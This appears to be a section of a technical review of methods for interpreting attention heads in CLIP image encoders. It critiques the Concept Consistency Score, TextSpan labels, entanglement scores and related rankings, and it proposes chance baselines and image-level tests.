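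The score carries some information, since a list of unrelated sentences can't score 5 under a narrow label. But a list in which a human reader sees no common theme can still get a middling score. One example is Gandelsman and colleagues' list for head 9 in layer 22 of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, which ranges from food to futuristic technology. In the appendix of the CCS paper, the head with that number has the label "Activities" and a score of 3. If the lists are about the same in both papers, the label names a theme that few readers would have noticed.

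CCS can also be too low for a consistent head. In the same model, the heads for letters and shapes correctly get a 5, but the counting head (layer 23, head 10) isn't listed in any of the three bands, so its score must be 2 or 4. Its theme is clear only when you read the descriptions together, and CCS is based on a separate judgement of each one. For example, "Image with four people" doesn't obviously belong under "Numbers", or under whatever label ChatGPT chose.

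Holding some descriptions back could reduce the circularity. ChatGPT could write the label from the first, third and fifth descriptions, and the judges could test it on the second and fourth. A label that captured a real theme should also fit the descriptions ChatGPT hadn't seen. Madasu and colleagues varied the number of descriptions for a different purpose. Thoughtworks reports that using more than five changed accuracy on two image sets by only 1 to 3% in most cases and left the ordering of the results unchanged. This supports using five descriptions in the pruning experiments, but it doesn't show whether a head's label would fit new ones.

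CCS also gives all five descriptions equal weight, regardless of how much of the head's variation each one explains. A head could get a 4 because the four descriptions that explain the least variation agree with each other, even if the one that explains the most does not match them. Weighting each match by the share of variance its description explains would fix this, and TextSpan already computes the values needed.

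### Broad labels

The most serious problem with the scores as published is that some labels fit nearly everything. Of the 79 heads with a score of 5, 31 have a label that could apply to most pictures or most sentences about pictures:

| Label of heads with a CCS of 5 | Heads |
|---|---|
| Objects | 13 |
| Descriptions or Descriptive | 10 |
| Subjects | 5 |
| Visual | 3 |
| Locations | 20 |
| Colors | 11 |
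| Other labels, such as Animals, Letters and Shapes | 17 |

The first four rows make up 39% of the high band, and a score of 5 under one of these labels is weak evidence that a head is specialised. These rows account for half of the high-band heads in the four base models (21 of 42) and about a quarter in the two large models (10 of 37).

The judges don't apply such labels the same way each time. Five heads labelled "Descriptions" have a score of 3, so for each of them the judges must have decided that two sentences written to describe images are not descriptions.

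The opposite happens at the low end of the scale, where 17 of the 36 heads with a score of 0 or 1 have a label such as "Diverse", "Varied" or "Variety". These words can describe a list but hardly a single sentence, so a head with such a label is almost certain to score badly. The low score may well be deserved, but "Descriptions" also looks like a label for a list with no common theme, and it leads to a 5. A mixed list may therefore score at the top or the bottom of the scale depending on which vague word ChatGPT happened to pick.

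### What chance alone would give

A score of 3 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless list would score. Madasu and colleagues don't give a figure for this in their May 2025 paper, and their project page for the version published that November doesn't mention one. They do compare pruning high-scoring heads with pruning random heads, but that is a control for the pruning experiment, not for the score. Thoughtworks lists two limitations of the work, neither of which concerns chance scores. The authors tested only CLIP models, and they checked the labels manually, which would be hard to do on a larger scale.

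A simple calculation suggests that the chance level is well above zero. Suppose the pool contained ten properties with equal numbers of sentences, each sentence belonged to only one property, and we drew five sentences at random. If the labeller always named the most common property in the draw, the score would be 2 or more in 70% of cases and 3 or more in 9%, with an average of 1.8. The average CCS of the 320 real heads is 3.3, so their lists probably do contain more agreement than chance would produce. However, a score of 2 is almost no evidence of consistency. The comparison also overstates the real heads' advantage over chance, because the imagined labeller never uses a broad label.

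Researchers could measure the chance level directly with a few controls:

- **Random sentences.** Draw five sentences from the pool, let ChatGPT label them, and have the same judges score them. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how far a label can be made to fit an arbitrary list.
- **Shuffled labels.** Give each head the label of another head and score it again. A narrow label such as "Letters" should fall close to 0 on most other heads, while "Descriptions" should keep most of its score.
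- **Artificial heads.** Run TextSpan on made-up outputs that vary as much as a real head's but in random directions. This would also catch any agreement that comes from the make-up of the pool, such as its many place names.

The second control leads to a correction for broad labels. If the judges accept a share b of the sentences in the pool as matches for a label, a random list would score 5b on average and would reach 5 with probability b⁵. A random list would therefore get a perfect score about one time in three if the label fits 80% of the pool, but only one time in 100,000 if it fits 10%. Publishing b next to each label would show readers how easily a score of 5 could arise by chance.

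There is a precedent for building the baseline into the score. *FaCT* (2025), a study of how to explain the decisions of image models through concepts, measures whether the image regions that activate a concept resemble one another, according to a separate vision model called DINOv2. It then subtracts the result for a "random" concept, which has an arbitrary region in every image:

$$C^2\text{-score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Consistency}^{k} - \text{Consistency}^{\text{rand}}$$

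In this formula, K is the number of concepts. A score of zero means the concepts are no more consistent than random ones, so the scale has a natural starting point that CCS lacks. The method also needs no labels, because it compares images with images.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) likewise sorts CLIP's heads without naming what they do. Its Clarity Score takes a set of images for each concept found in a head and averages the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors over all pairs. This requires no sentence pool, labeller or judges, but it measures something different from CCS. Pictures that share a printed letter may have nothing else in common, so a concept for letter shapes gets a low Clarity Score however reliably the head detects it. A head for letters can therefore get a 5 from the language-model judges and still rank near the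 bottom on Clarity Score. The paper uses low scores to find heads that respond to written text.

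## Does a head's explanation hold from one image to the next?

The Concept Consistency Score (CCS) measures agreement among five sentences that TextSpan picked for a head using a whole set of images, and Madasu and colleagues don't show the judges any of those images. We therefore can't infer from a score of 5 that the head's output on a particular image has anything to do with its label.

Suppose a head's output varies along 45 perpendicular directions. Five match colour sentences and have a variance of 2 each, while the other forty match unrelated sentences and have a variance of 1 each. TextSpan picks the five colour sentences, and the head gets a CCS of 5. But colour accounts for only 10 of the 50 units of variance, so four-fifths of the variation in the head's output across images concerns something else.

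A few unusual images can have a similar effect. Suppose a head's output moves 7 units towards "A photo with the letter T" on the 2% of images that show a T, and 0 units on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.96. Four other letters do the same, each on a different 2% of the images. On every image, the output also moves 0.9 units towards or away from a sentence about lighting, which gives a variance of 0.81. All five descriptions will then be about letters, even though only the lighting part changes on 90% of the images.

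### Positive and negative projections

To see what a head does on one image, we can measure how far its output lies in the direction of a sentence. For image k and sentence t, this signed projection is

$$p_k(t) = \frac{\langle r_t,\; c_k - c_{\text{avg}}\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

As before, c_k is the head's output on the image, c_avg is its average output, and r_t is the sentence's vector in the space of the head's outputs. A positive value means the head raises the match between image and sentence more than it does on average, and a negative value means it raises the match less or lowers it.

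TextSpan picks sentences by variance, so a sentence can be on a head's list because the head raises its match with some images or because the head lowers its match with others. For example, "Image with a red color" could be listed because the head raises the match for red buses, or because it does little for red buses and strongly lowers the match for green lawns.

How much this matters depends on the property. Images with a strongly negative projection on "High-contrast black and white" may well be colourful or soft in tone, so colour is still a fair label. But a strongly negative projection on "Photo taken in Paris, France" doesn't indicate where a photo was taken, or even whether it shows a place. So a head's positive images can share an obvious theme while its negative images share none.

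### Retrieved images and heatmaps

Most of the published image-level evidence comes from the images that best match a head's descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues checked three randomly chosen heads against images from ImageNet's validation set. Choosing the heads at random helped avoid showing only the clearest ones. However, the researchers looked at only the three best matches for each description, 90 images in all, and didn't report how many fitted. The validation set has 50,000 images, so each description was tested on the top 0.006%. They also didn't compare the results with those of other heads. If an unrelated head ranked the same red pictures first for "Image with a red color", the match would be weak evidence that the first head specialises in colour.

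They also searched with one head's output and no sentence, by computing the inner product of the head's outputs on two images. This comparison uses the whole output, including whatever the five descriptions miss. For one photograph, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects.

The heatmaps for single heads show the most positive and the most negative of the head's 60 descriptions for each picture, one of the few places where the negative end appears. For the picture with the Eiffel Tower, the most positive description is "Photo taken in Paris, France". It isn't among that head's first five, which name Thailand, the Netherlands, the southeastern United States, the Australian bushlands and Spain, so the location theme extends beyond the five sentences that a score would use. But the best of 60 sentences will often fit a picture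 fairly well.

These examples are illustrations, since nobody counted how often they hold. Gandelsman and colleagues tested their heatmaps on 4,276 images with annotated outlines, and the maps correctly classified 75.21% of pixels as object or background. But those maps add up the contributions of all heads, so the figure isn't evidence about any single head.

Madasu and colleagues built an application, CLIP-InterpreT, that lets users make such illustrations from their own pictures. A user uploads an image, picks one of six models, and chooses among five analyses:

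- **Neighbours by property.** The tool combines the outputs of all heads with a given label and finds the four most similar ImageNet images. For a tiger and the label "colors", it returned pictures with orange, black and green in them.
- **Neighbours by head.** The tool does the same with a single head. For a photo of pandas, a colour head returned pictures with similar colours, and an animal head returned animals.
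- **Neighbours of a text.** The tool retrieves the images that best match a sentence according to one head.
- **Heatmap by head.** The tool marks the parts of the picture that match a sentence according to one head. With a "weather" head, it marked the sun for "Hot Summer".
- **Contrast of two texts.** The tool shows which regions match one sentence better than another, such as "tornado" and "thunderstorm".

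Users can choose the images, so they can look for cases where a head doesn't match its label. The paper shows only successful examples and doesn't report how many the researchers tried. The description of one example contains an error, because it places a colour head in layer 21 of ViT-B-16, which has only 12 layers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, make heatmaps in a different way. They start from the match between an image and a text, and compute how strongly it responds to small changes in each entry, or channel, of the last attention layer's output. The importance of patch i is

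$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

In this formula, w_c is the response for channel c, v_ic is the patch's value in that channel, and λ_i is a weight based on how relevant the patch is to the class token. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the map leaves out patches that lower the match.

Zhao and colleagues drew separate maps for the heads of a ViT-B-16, using the words "dog" and "car". The heads highlighted different regions, and not only the named object. This suggests that the heads carry different information, but it's again an illustration. Their measurements are for a map of the whole model, made by merging the heads of the attention layer into one. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, 0.5% at a time for 100 steps, ImageNet accuracy averaged 24.6% over the steps, against 28.5% for the next best method, so the map does find pixels that CLIP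 relies on. One could test a single head the same way, by deleting the patches its map highlights and checking whether its projection on the sentence falls.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, come closer to measuring whether descriptions fit images. Their method derives descriptions from a head's weights. To test it, they retrieved the best-matching images from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures, and asked a vision-language model to rate how well each set of images fitted its description. They tested TextSpan the same way, with its original pool and a larger one, and concluded that TextSpan's descriptions are coarser and miss part of what a head does. However, they publish the ratings as averages per layer, and the ratings also cover only the top images.

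### The share of images that fit the label

A more direct test would use every image in a set. For each image, we find the sentence in the whole pool with the largest projection, and then count how often that sentence fits the head's label C_h:

$$t_k^* = \arg\max_{t\,\in\,\text{pool}} p_k(t), \qquad \text{Share}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[t_k^* \text{ fits } C_h\big]$$

The search has to cover the whole pool. If it covered only the head's own five descriptions, every head with a CCS of 5 would automatically get a share of 100%. Subtracting the head's average output also matters, because otherwise one sentence could rank first for every image because the head always adds something in that sentence's direction.

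Here is an invented example for a head labelled "Colors", whose top description is "Image with a red color":

| Image | Projection on the top description | Best-matching sentence | Its projection | Fits "Colors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 3.1 | Image with a red color | 3.1 | yes |
| Fire engine | 2.8 | Image with a red color | 2.8 | yes |
| Lemon | 0.4 | Image with a yellow color | 2.5 | yes |
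| Old portrait | 0.2 | Sepia-toned photograph | 1.9 | yes |
| Lawn | −2.4 | An image with cold green tones | 2.3 | yes |
| Pine forest | −2.2 | An image with cold green tones | 2.0 | yes |
| Snowy field | −0.9 | Serene winter wonderland | 1.1 | no |
| Street at night | −0.5 | Bustling cityscape at night | 0.9 | no |
| Two dogs | −0.3 | An image with dogs | 0.7 | no |
| Laptop | −0.2 | A laptop | 0.6 | no |

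The share is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A retrieval test on the same images would look perfect, because the two pictures that best match the top description are a red bus and a fire engine. The lawn has a strongly negative projection on that description but still counts as a success, because its best match is another colour.

The four failures all have small projections, so the head adds little to those images. If we weight each image by the projection of its best match, the share rises to 82% (14.6 out of 17.9). Both numbers are worth publishing, because the plain share shows how often the label applies and the weighted share shows whether it applies when the head has a large effect.

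Ten images are far too few in practice, because a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true share of about 26% to 88%. With 10,000 images, the range would narrow to about one percentage point either way. Like CCS, the share needs a baseline to account for broad labels, and shuffling the labels between heads would again provide one.

### Two halves and two datasets

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether TextSpan would produce it again. We can split an image set into random halves A and B, run TextSpan on each, and compare the two lists. Counting shared sentences is simple but too strict, because a change from "Image with a pink color" to "Image with a purple color" would count as a complete miss. It's better to compare the spaces that the lists span:

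$$\text{Overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\,\text{tr}(P_A P_B)$$

Here m is the number of descriptions, P_A and P_B are the matrices that project onto the spans of the first and second lists, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The overlap is 1 if the two lists span the same space and 0 if their spans are perpendicular. Two random sets of five directions in a head's 64 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.08.

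With large sets, most heads would probably do well on this test. If the projections roughly followed a bell curve, 25,000 images would be enough to estimate each variance to within about 1%, so only sentences that were nearly tied would change places. A high overlap would therefore be weak evidence for a description, while a low one would be a serious problem. Heads that depend on a few unusual images, such as the letter head described above, are most at risk of a low overlap.

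Random halves contain the same kinds of pictures, so a head's list could be stable on ImageNet and still change on street scenes or drawings. To test this, we can run TextSpan on two datasets X and Y and compare the result with what random splitting alone produces:

$$\text{Drop}(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Overlap}(X_1,X_2) + \text{Overlap}(Y_1,Y_2)\big] - \text{Overlap}(X_1,Y_1)$$

The subscripts mark the random halves of each dataset, and all four halves should have the same number of images. A drop near zero would mean that changing the dataset matters no more than resampling it.

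Nobody appears to have published a split-half comparison for any of CLIP's heads, or the share of images that fit a head's label. Nobody seems to have systematically compared TextSpan's lists across datasets either.

### How much heads change between datasets

The nearest published result compares principal components instead of sentences. Basile and colleagues ran several vision transformers on ImageNet and 13 other sets, including photographs, drawings, satellite images, handwritten digits and random noise. For each head, they computed the principal components on each set and compared them with those on ImageNet. Their measure repeatedly pairs the two most similar components that are still unpaired, and weights each pair by how much the head's output varies along both:

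$$s_n = \big(u_i^{\top} v_j\big)\,w_1^i\,w_2^j, \qquad \text{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_1^n w_2^n)^2}}$$

The vectors u_i and v_j are the components chosen in round n, one from each dataset, and the w's are their weights. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, heads in the first layers had almost the same components on every dataset. Similarity decreased with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out as similar. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* includes the same comparison. Unfortunately, the late layers are the ones researchers publish head scores for.

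Basile and colleagues nevertheless conclude that specialised heads keep their roles, and some of their cases support this. The counting head (layer 23, head 10) stood out on two sets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed from house numbers. A head for seasons (layer 22, head 7) stood out on several sets with outdoor scenes. But head 11 in layer 22, which they describe as specialised in shades of grey, had very different components on ImageNet than on a set of greyscale drawings. The head may still have the same role on drawings. If every picture is grey, its response to colour can't vary much, so smaller differences become its main components. The same problem would affect TextSpan, so a list made from drawings could miss the head's usual role.

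In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues made a related comparison in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They picked the most relevant heads for each dataset and measured how many each pair of datasets shared. Datasets with related content shared more, including three that contain numbers but look quite different. This is good evidence that heads have stable roles, but these heads are in LLaVA's language model, not CLIP's image encoder.

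### Image-level scores for other parts of a network

Researchers have gone further with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a MonoSemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a feature look alike. It rescales each feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and then averages the similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the feature:

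$$MS^k = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k\; s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k}$$

Here ã is the rescaled activation of feature k, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of images n and m according to the vision model DINOv2. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. Under that formula, a feature active on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the researchers presumably computed the weighted average.

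They also checked the score against people's judgments, which nobody seems to have done for CLIP's heads. In 1,000 questions, participants chose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. Their choices matched the score 79.0% of the time overall, 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. In a large CLIP model, the best original neurons scored 0.01, while the best features from the widest autoencoders scored 1.00. These are top scores, not averages, and a feature active on only two nearly identical pictures could also reach 1.00.

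To use this score on a head, we'd need a single number per image, such as the projection on one description. These projections are signed, so rescaling them would cause a problem. In the ten-image example, the lawn has the lowest projection on redness and would get an activation of 0, but the laptop, which has almost nothing to do with redness, would get 0.40. Scoring the positive and negative images separately would avoid this, and would also show whether the negative images share a theme of their own.

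Scores also depend on which model compares the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of images from a general collection. It was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3, and MonoSemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. A high score can therefore come from using a model that gives most pairs of images a high similarity. This also affects the Clarity Score for concepts found in CLIP's heads, because it uses CLIP's own vectors.

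Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside model by comparing which other features each pair of images activates, dividing the number active on both images by the number active on at least one. Attention heads don't switch on and off as these features do, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. A simpler correction for heads would be to subtract the average similarity of random pairs, much as *FaCT* subtracts the score of a random concept.

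## How is the specialisation of different heads on different properties scored?

Madasu and colleagues introduced the entanglement score in 2024 to measure how far heads divide the properties among themselves, which the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) does not measure. If all 64 scored heads in a model each had five descriptions of colour, every head would get the top CCS, although none would do anything that the others don't. Madasu and colleagues define the entanglement score as "the mean frequency at which heads exhibit the same TEXTSPAN ...", where the label is the one-word property that ChatGPT gave the head. A higher score means more sharing, and zero means all the heads are disentangled from each other. They give no formula, and several would fit this definition.

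### Four readings of one definition

For example, eight heads could have the labels colour, colour, location, location, shape, shape, texture and letters. H is the number of heads, L is the number of distinct labels, and n_p is the number of heads with label p.

| Reading | Formula | Eight heads | If all eight labels differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads whose label another head also has | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{n_p \geq 2} n_p$ | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 |
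| One minus distinct labels over heads | $1 - \frac{L}{H}$ | 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Share of heads with the commonest label | $\frac{\max_p n_p}{H}$ | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Share of pairs of heads with the same label | $\frac{\sum_p n_p(n_p-1)}{H(H-1)}$ | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0 |

The same change can lower the score under one formula and raise it under another. If ChatGPT had labelled one of the shape heads "colour", the first value would fall to 0.625, the second would stay at 0.375, and the last two would rise to 0.375 and 0.143.

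The published values almost certainly rule out the fourth formula. Each of the six values is a whole number of heads divided by 48 or 64, truncated to three decimals (21 to 26 heads in the base models, 22 and 23 in the large ones). The first three formulas always give such fractions, but the fourth would very rarely do so six times in a row. The third formula conflicts with the statement about zero, because the most common label always has at least one head.

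The head labels that Madasu and colleagues published with CCS in 2025 allow a further check if they match the 2024 labels. The published labels cover the 190 heads with a CCS of 0, 1, 3 or 5 and omit the other 130.

- **Commonest label.** In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, no label occurs more than three times among the 28 listed heads. Even if the other 20 heads all had one of those labels, the count would be 23, and the published value needs 24.
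- **Heads that share a label.** In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, 23 listed heads already share a label with another listed head, which is exactly the published count. The other 24 heads would each need a label found nowhere else in the model.
- **Distinct labels.** The OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 would need all 17 of its unlisted heads to repeat a label from the lists, while OpenAI's ViT-L-14 would need 19 of its 24 unlisted heads to bring in new ones.

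The first reading is therefore impossible with these labels, and the other two are unlikely. Either the values came from another formula, or ChatGPT labelled the heads differently for the two papers. Different labels could also partly explain the gap between the papers' consistency scores.

### Broad and narrow labels

Any formula that counts labels depends on how broad the labels are. The same eight heads could have these three sets of labels:

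| Labels | Heads that share a label | One minus distinct labels over heads |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance (five heads), content (three heads) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Colour, location and shape (two heads each), texture, letters | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Warm colours, muted colours, cities, deserts, round shapes, angular shapes, texture, letters | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Broader labels raise entanglement, and they also raise consistency because more descriptions fit them. So if one model has higher consistency and lower entanglement than another, a general difference in label width can't explain the whole pattern, since it would move both scores in the same direction.

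The effect is large enough to matter for the published models. ChatGPT labelled four of the listed heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 "Locations" and another "Location". The labels for this model also include both "Descriptions" and "Descriptive", as well as "Variety", "Varied" and "Diverse". Merging these near-synonyms would remove four distinct labels and raise the score from the second formula by 4/48, or 0.083. The published scores of the four base models differ by at most 0.104.

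Vague labels cause a different error, because counting shared labels treats the three "Diverse" heads in OpenAI's ViT-L-14 as having the same role, and likewise the three "Diversity" heads. It would be better to leave such heads out and report how many there are. Researchers could also give ChatGPT one fixed list of labels for all models, which would keep the width constant and prevent a plural from being counted as a new property.

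### Nine consistent heads for one property

OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has 16 heads with a CCS of 5, but they have only seven different labels, and nine of them are labelled "Locations". Four more location heads and a head labelled "Countries" have a CCS of 3. In the OpenCLIP model of the same size, the 21 heads with a CCS of 5 have 14 different labels, and only four are labelled "Locations". A high CCS therefore means that a head's descriptions agree, but it does not mean that the head's role is unique.

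The nine heads could also share a label without being duplicates. One could separate deserts from forests, another could separate European from Asian buildings, and a third could respond to the language on street signs. TextSpan could describe each of them with five place names. For example, its descriptions of head 11 in layer 21 of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 are Cyprus, Ontario, Rio de Janeiro, the Arizona desert and the Scottish highlands. These places differ in climate, landscape and architecture, and the head could be responding to any of these.

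Whether the heads are duplicates matters for editing the model, because switching off one of nine heads that carry the same information may have little effect. If the heads carry different information, switching one off could remove one kind of geographical knowledge and leave the rest.

### Ranking heads for a chosen property

Giving each head one label also hides properties that are nobody's main theme. In this invented example, each number is the share of a head's variance that a list of words for the property can explain:

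| Head | Colour | Location | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If each head had only one label, A and B would be colour heads and C would be the only location head. The full table shows that B also carries location information and that no head specialises in shape. Filling in such a table requires starting with a property and measuring every head against it.

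Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi introduced a ranking of this kind in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024). Basile and colleagues use it in *ResiDual*, with the class names of an image collection as the property. They take the space T that the text vectors of the class names span, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in it. They then correlate a head's output with the model's final output and average over the images:

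$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{corr}\big(P_T\, c_k^{h},\; P_T\, M_{\text{image}}(I_k)\big)$$

Here c_k^h is the output of head h on image k, P_T is the projection onto T, and corr is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two vectors.

To test the ranking, they kept the top 5% of the heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, about 19 of 384, and set every other term in the sum to zero, including the MLPs. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 73% over ten image collections, compared with 70% for the whole model and 33% for the same number of random heads. So the ranking finds heads that are useful for a task. But a version without the projection, which ignores the class names, reached 71%. The class names made a clear difference mainly for digits, raising accuracy on handwritten digits from 74% to 84%, compared with 54% for the whole model. For most of the other collections,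 the ranking seems to find heads that agree with the final output in general. The score also misses heads that carry information about the property but push against the final output, because their negative correlation puts them at the bottom of the ranking.

### Head Pursuit

Basile and colleagues rank heads by explained variance in *Head Pursuit*. Its main experiments are on models that generate text, so its results are not direct evidence about CLIP's image encoder. The models include Mistral-7B, which works with text alone, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which also accepts images. Such a model has a matrix with one vector for every token (a word or part of a word) that it can write. This matrix plays the part that the pool of sentences plays in TextSpan. For a property such as colours, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for colour words, which form the dictionary D. If the rows of the matrix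 C are the head's outputs on a set of examples, the procedure is:

1. Start with the residual R = C, since nothing has been explained yet.
2. Pick the word whose vector has the largest total inner product with the residual, ignoring signs:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_k \big|\langle D[j],\, R[k]\rangle\big|$$

3. Find the weighted sums of all the words picked so far that come closest to the outputs, by least squares.
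4. Subtract these sums from C to get the new residual, and return to step 2. The experiments typically use 50 rounds.

A head's score is the fraction of the variance in its output that the final sums explain. The rule in step 2 picks words by absolute size, whereas TextSpan uses variance. The rule can therefore pick a word that the head promotes equally on every example, unless the user subtracts the average output first.

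With the full dictionary, the procedure gives lists much like TextSpan's. One head in Mistral-7B gets "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another gets "9", "1", "3", "7" and "five".

Basile and colleagues checked the property rankings by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs. They tested for specialisation by comparing the effect on questions about the property with the effect on other questions. In Mistral-7B, they reversed the eight heads ranked highest for country names, 0.8% of the total. The model got noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with a simpler method, which averages the scores a head gives to country names, harmed performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads were important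 but not specific to countries.

However, some heads will rank highest for a property even if no head specialises in it. In LLaVA, reversing the top eight heads for a collection of textures left accuracy at 101% of its original value, and reversing the top 16 left it at 94%. Basile and colleagues suggest that several heads perform the same function for textures. It may also be that the texture words don't fit any small group of heads well. A low value for the highest explained fraction would support this second explanation.

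Basile and colleagues measure the overlap between the top 16 heads for two image collections with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 16 that share eight heads have a similarity of 8/24, or 0.33. In a model with about 1,000 heads, two random sets of 16 would share about 0.25 heads on average, so chance does not explain the substantial overlap between collections with related content.

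Part of that overlap may come from the dictionaries. For example, the collections of handwritten digits and photographed house numbers have the same ten classes and therefore the same words. The intervention gives better evidence, because reversing heads chosen for one collection also lowered accuracy on related ones. Reversing heads chosen for digits, for instance, affected recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. But traffic sign recognition is also the task that reversing random heads easily disrupts. With 32 random heads, a quarter of the trials left accuracy at half its original value or less.

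One could run *Head Pursuit* on CLIP by replacing the token vectors with sentence vectors. But if one also used TextSpan's step of projecting the sentences onto the head's output space, which has at most 64 dimensions, almost every property would seem to explain almost every head. Any 50 independent directions in that space explain about 78% of the variance of a head that varies equally in all 64. Without the projection, 50 random directions in the full 768 dimensions explain only about 6.5%. In either case, one should score a random word list of the same length as a control and subtract its score.

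### The shape of a head's outputs

Some measures don't need head labels or word lists. In *ResiDual*, Basile and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a head's outputs occupy, using 80,000 ImageNet images. Their linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Their second estimate uses the distances from each output to its two nearest neighbours, which also works when the outputs lie on a curved surface. The layer averages for the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 show how the two diverge:

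| Layer, counting from 0 | Linear estimate | Estimate that allows for curvature | Variance along the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 14 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 11% |
| 23 | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |

In the last layer, a head's output varies in about 19 independent ways, but it lies on a surface so curved that covering it takes about 60 straight directions. The figures for that layer are nearly the same in OpenAI's ViT-L-14.

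These figures measure how narrow a head is, which is related to specialisation but not identical to it. A head that tracked only brightness would have a very low dimension, even if the pool had no sentence about brightness. A head for letters needs many directions to tell 26 letters apart, so it could look broad although its role is clear. In the first layer, where one component explains half the variance, heads extract simple visual patterns that may not match any word.

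The same geometry could show whether two heads overlap. Since all heads write into the same space, Basile and colleagues' comparison of one head's principal components on two image collections would work equally well for two heads on one collection. For the nine location heads, it would show whether they write along the same directions. It would not show whether they do so on the same images. One head might add "Paris" when it detects the Eiffel Tower, and another when it detects French shop signs. To separate these cases, we can correlate the two heads' signed projections on a sentence t across images:

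$$r_{gh}(t) = \text{corr}_k\big(p_k^{g}(t),\; p_k^{h}(t)\big)$$

Two heads with similar components are close to duplicates if their correlation is near 1. If it is near 0, they add the same kind of information on different occasions, so a shared label would be right, but neither head is redundant.

### Attention to foreground and background

A newer measure looks at where heads read, instead of what they write. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, propose an index of how strongly heads separate objects from background. They use images with outlines that mark each patch as foreground or background. For each head, they add up the attention that every patch receives from all the others. They then compute the chance that a random foreground patch receives more than a random background patch, counting ties as half:

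$$A_h = \Pr(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r^+ = r^-), \qquad S_h = \max(A_h,\, 1 - A_h)$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the attention received by the foreground and the background patch. Suppose two foreground patches receive 5 and 3 units of attention, and three background patches receive 4, 2 and 1. The foreground patch receives more attention in five of the six pairs, so A_h is 0.83. A head with the opposite pattern would have an A_h of 0.17 but the same S_h. The index is the average of S_h over images, layers and heads, and ranges from 0.5 to 1.

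He and colleagues computed the index for 16 open models. The 11 models in which every patch can attend to every other scored between 0.610 and 0.648. The other five, which restrict attention to separate blocks of patches in most layers, scored between 0.584 and 0.586. The first group includes SigLIP2 (0.638), which like CLIP learns to match images with text, and DINOv3 (0.642), which learned from images without a language model. This kind of specialisation evidently doesn't depend on training with text.

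He and colleagues also trained nine image encoders that differed only in their attention design. Across eight of these, the index correlated with average performance on 22 tasks (r = 0.86, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). The sample is small, with one training run per design, and the design with the highest index did not perform best. They don't treat the correlation as causal.

The low end of the scale is also hard to interpret. Because S_h takes the larger of two values on every image, chance differences always push it above 0.5. Attention maps are often smooth, so neighbouring patches aren't independent observations. If an image had the equivalent of only 10 independent foreground patches and 15 background ones, a head with no preference would average about 0.60, close to the published scores. Averaging A_h over images before taking the maximum would remove most of this effect. It would also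 prevent high scores for heads that prefer objects in half the images and background in the other half. He and colleagues report that heads keep the same preference across images, so their scores might change little.

The index has a more basic limit as a measure of how heads divide up properties. It would be 1 if every head attended only to objects, even with no division of labour between them. It also can't distinguish a colour head from a shape head if both read from the same object.

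### What each measure can detect

The measures therefore give different answers in cases that matter for CLIP:

| Case | Entanglement score | Ranking by property | Comparison of output directions | Foreground index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two location heads that track different things | Counts them as overlapping | Separates them if the word lists are fine enough | Separates them | Can't tell |
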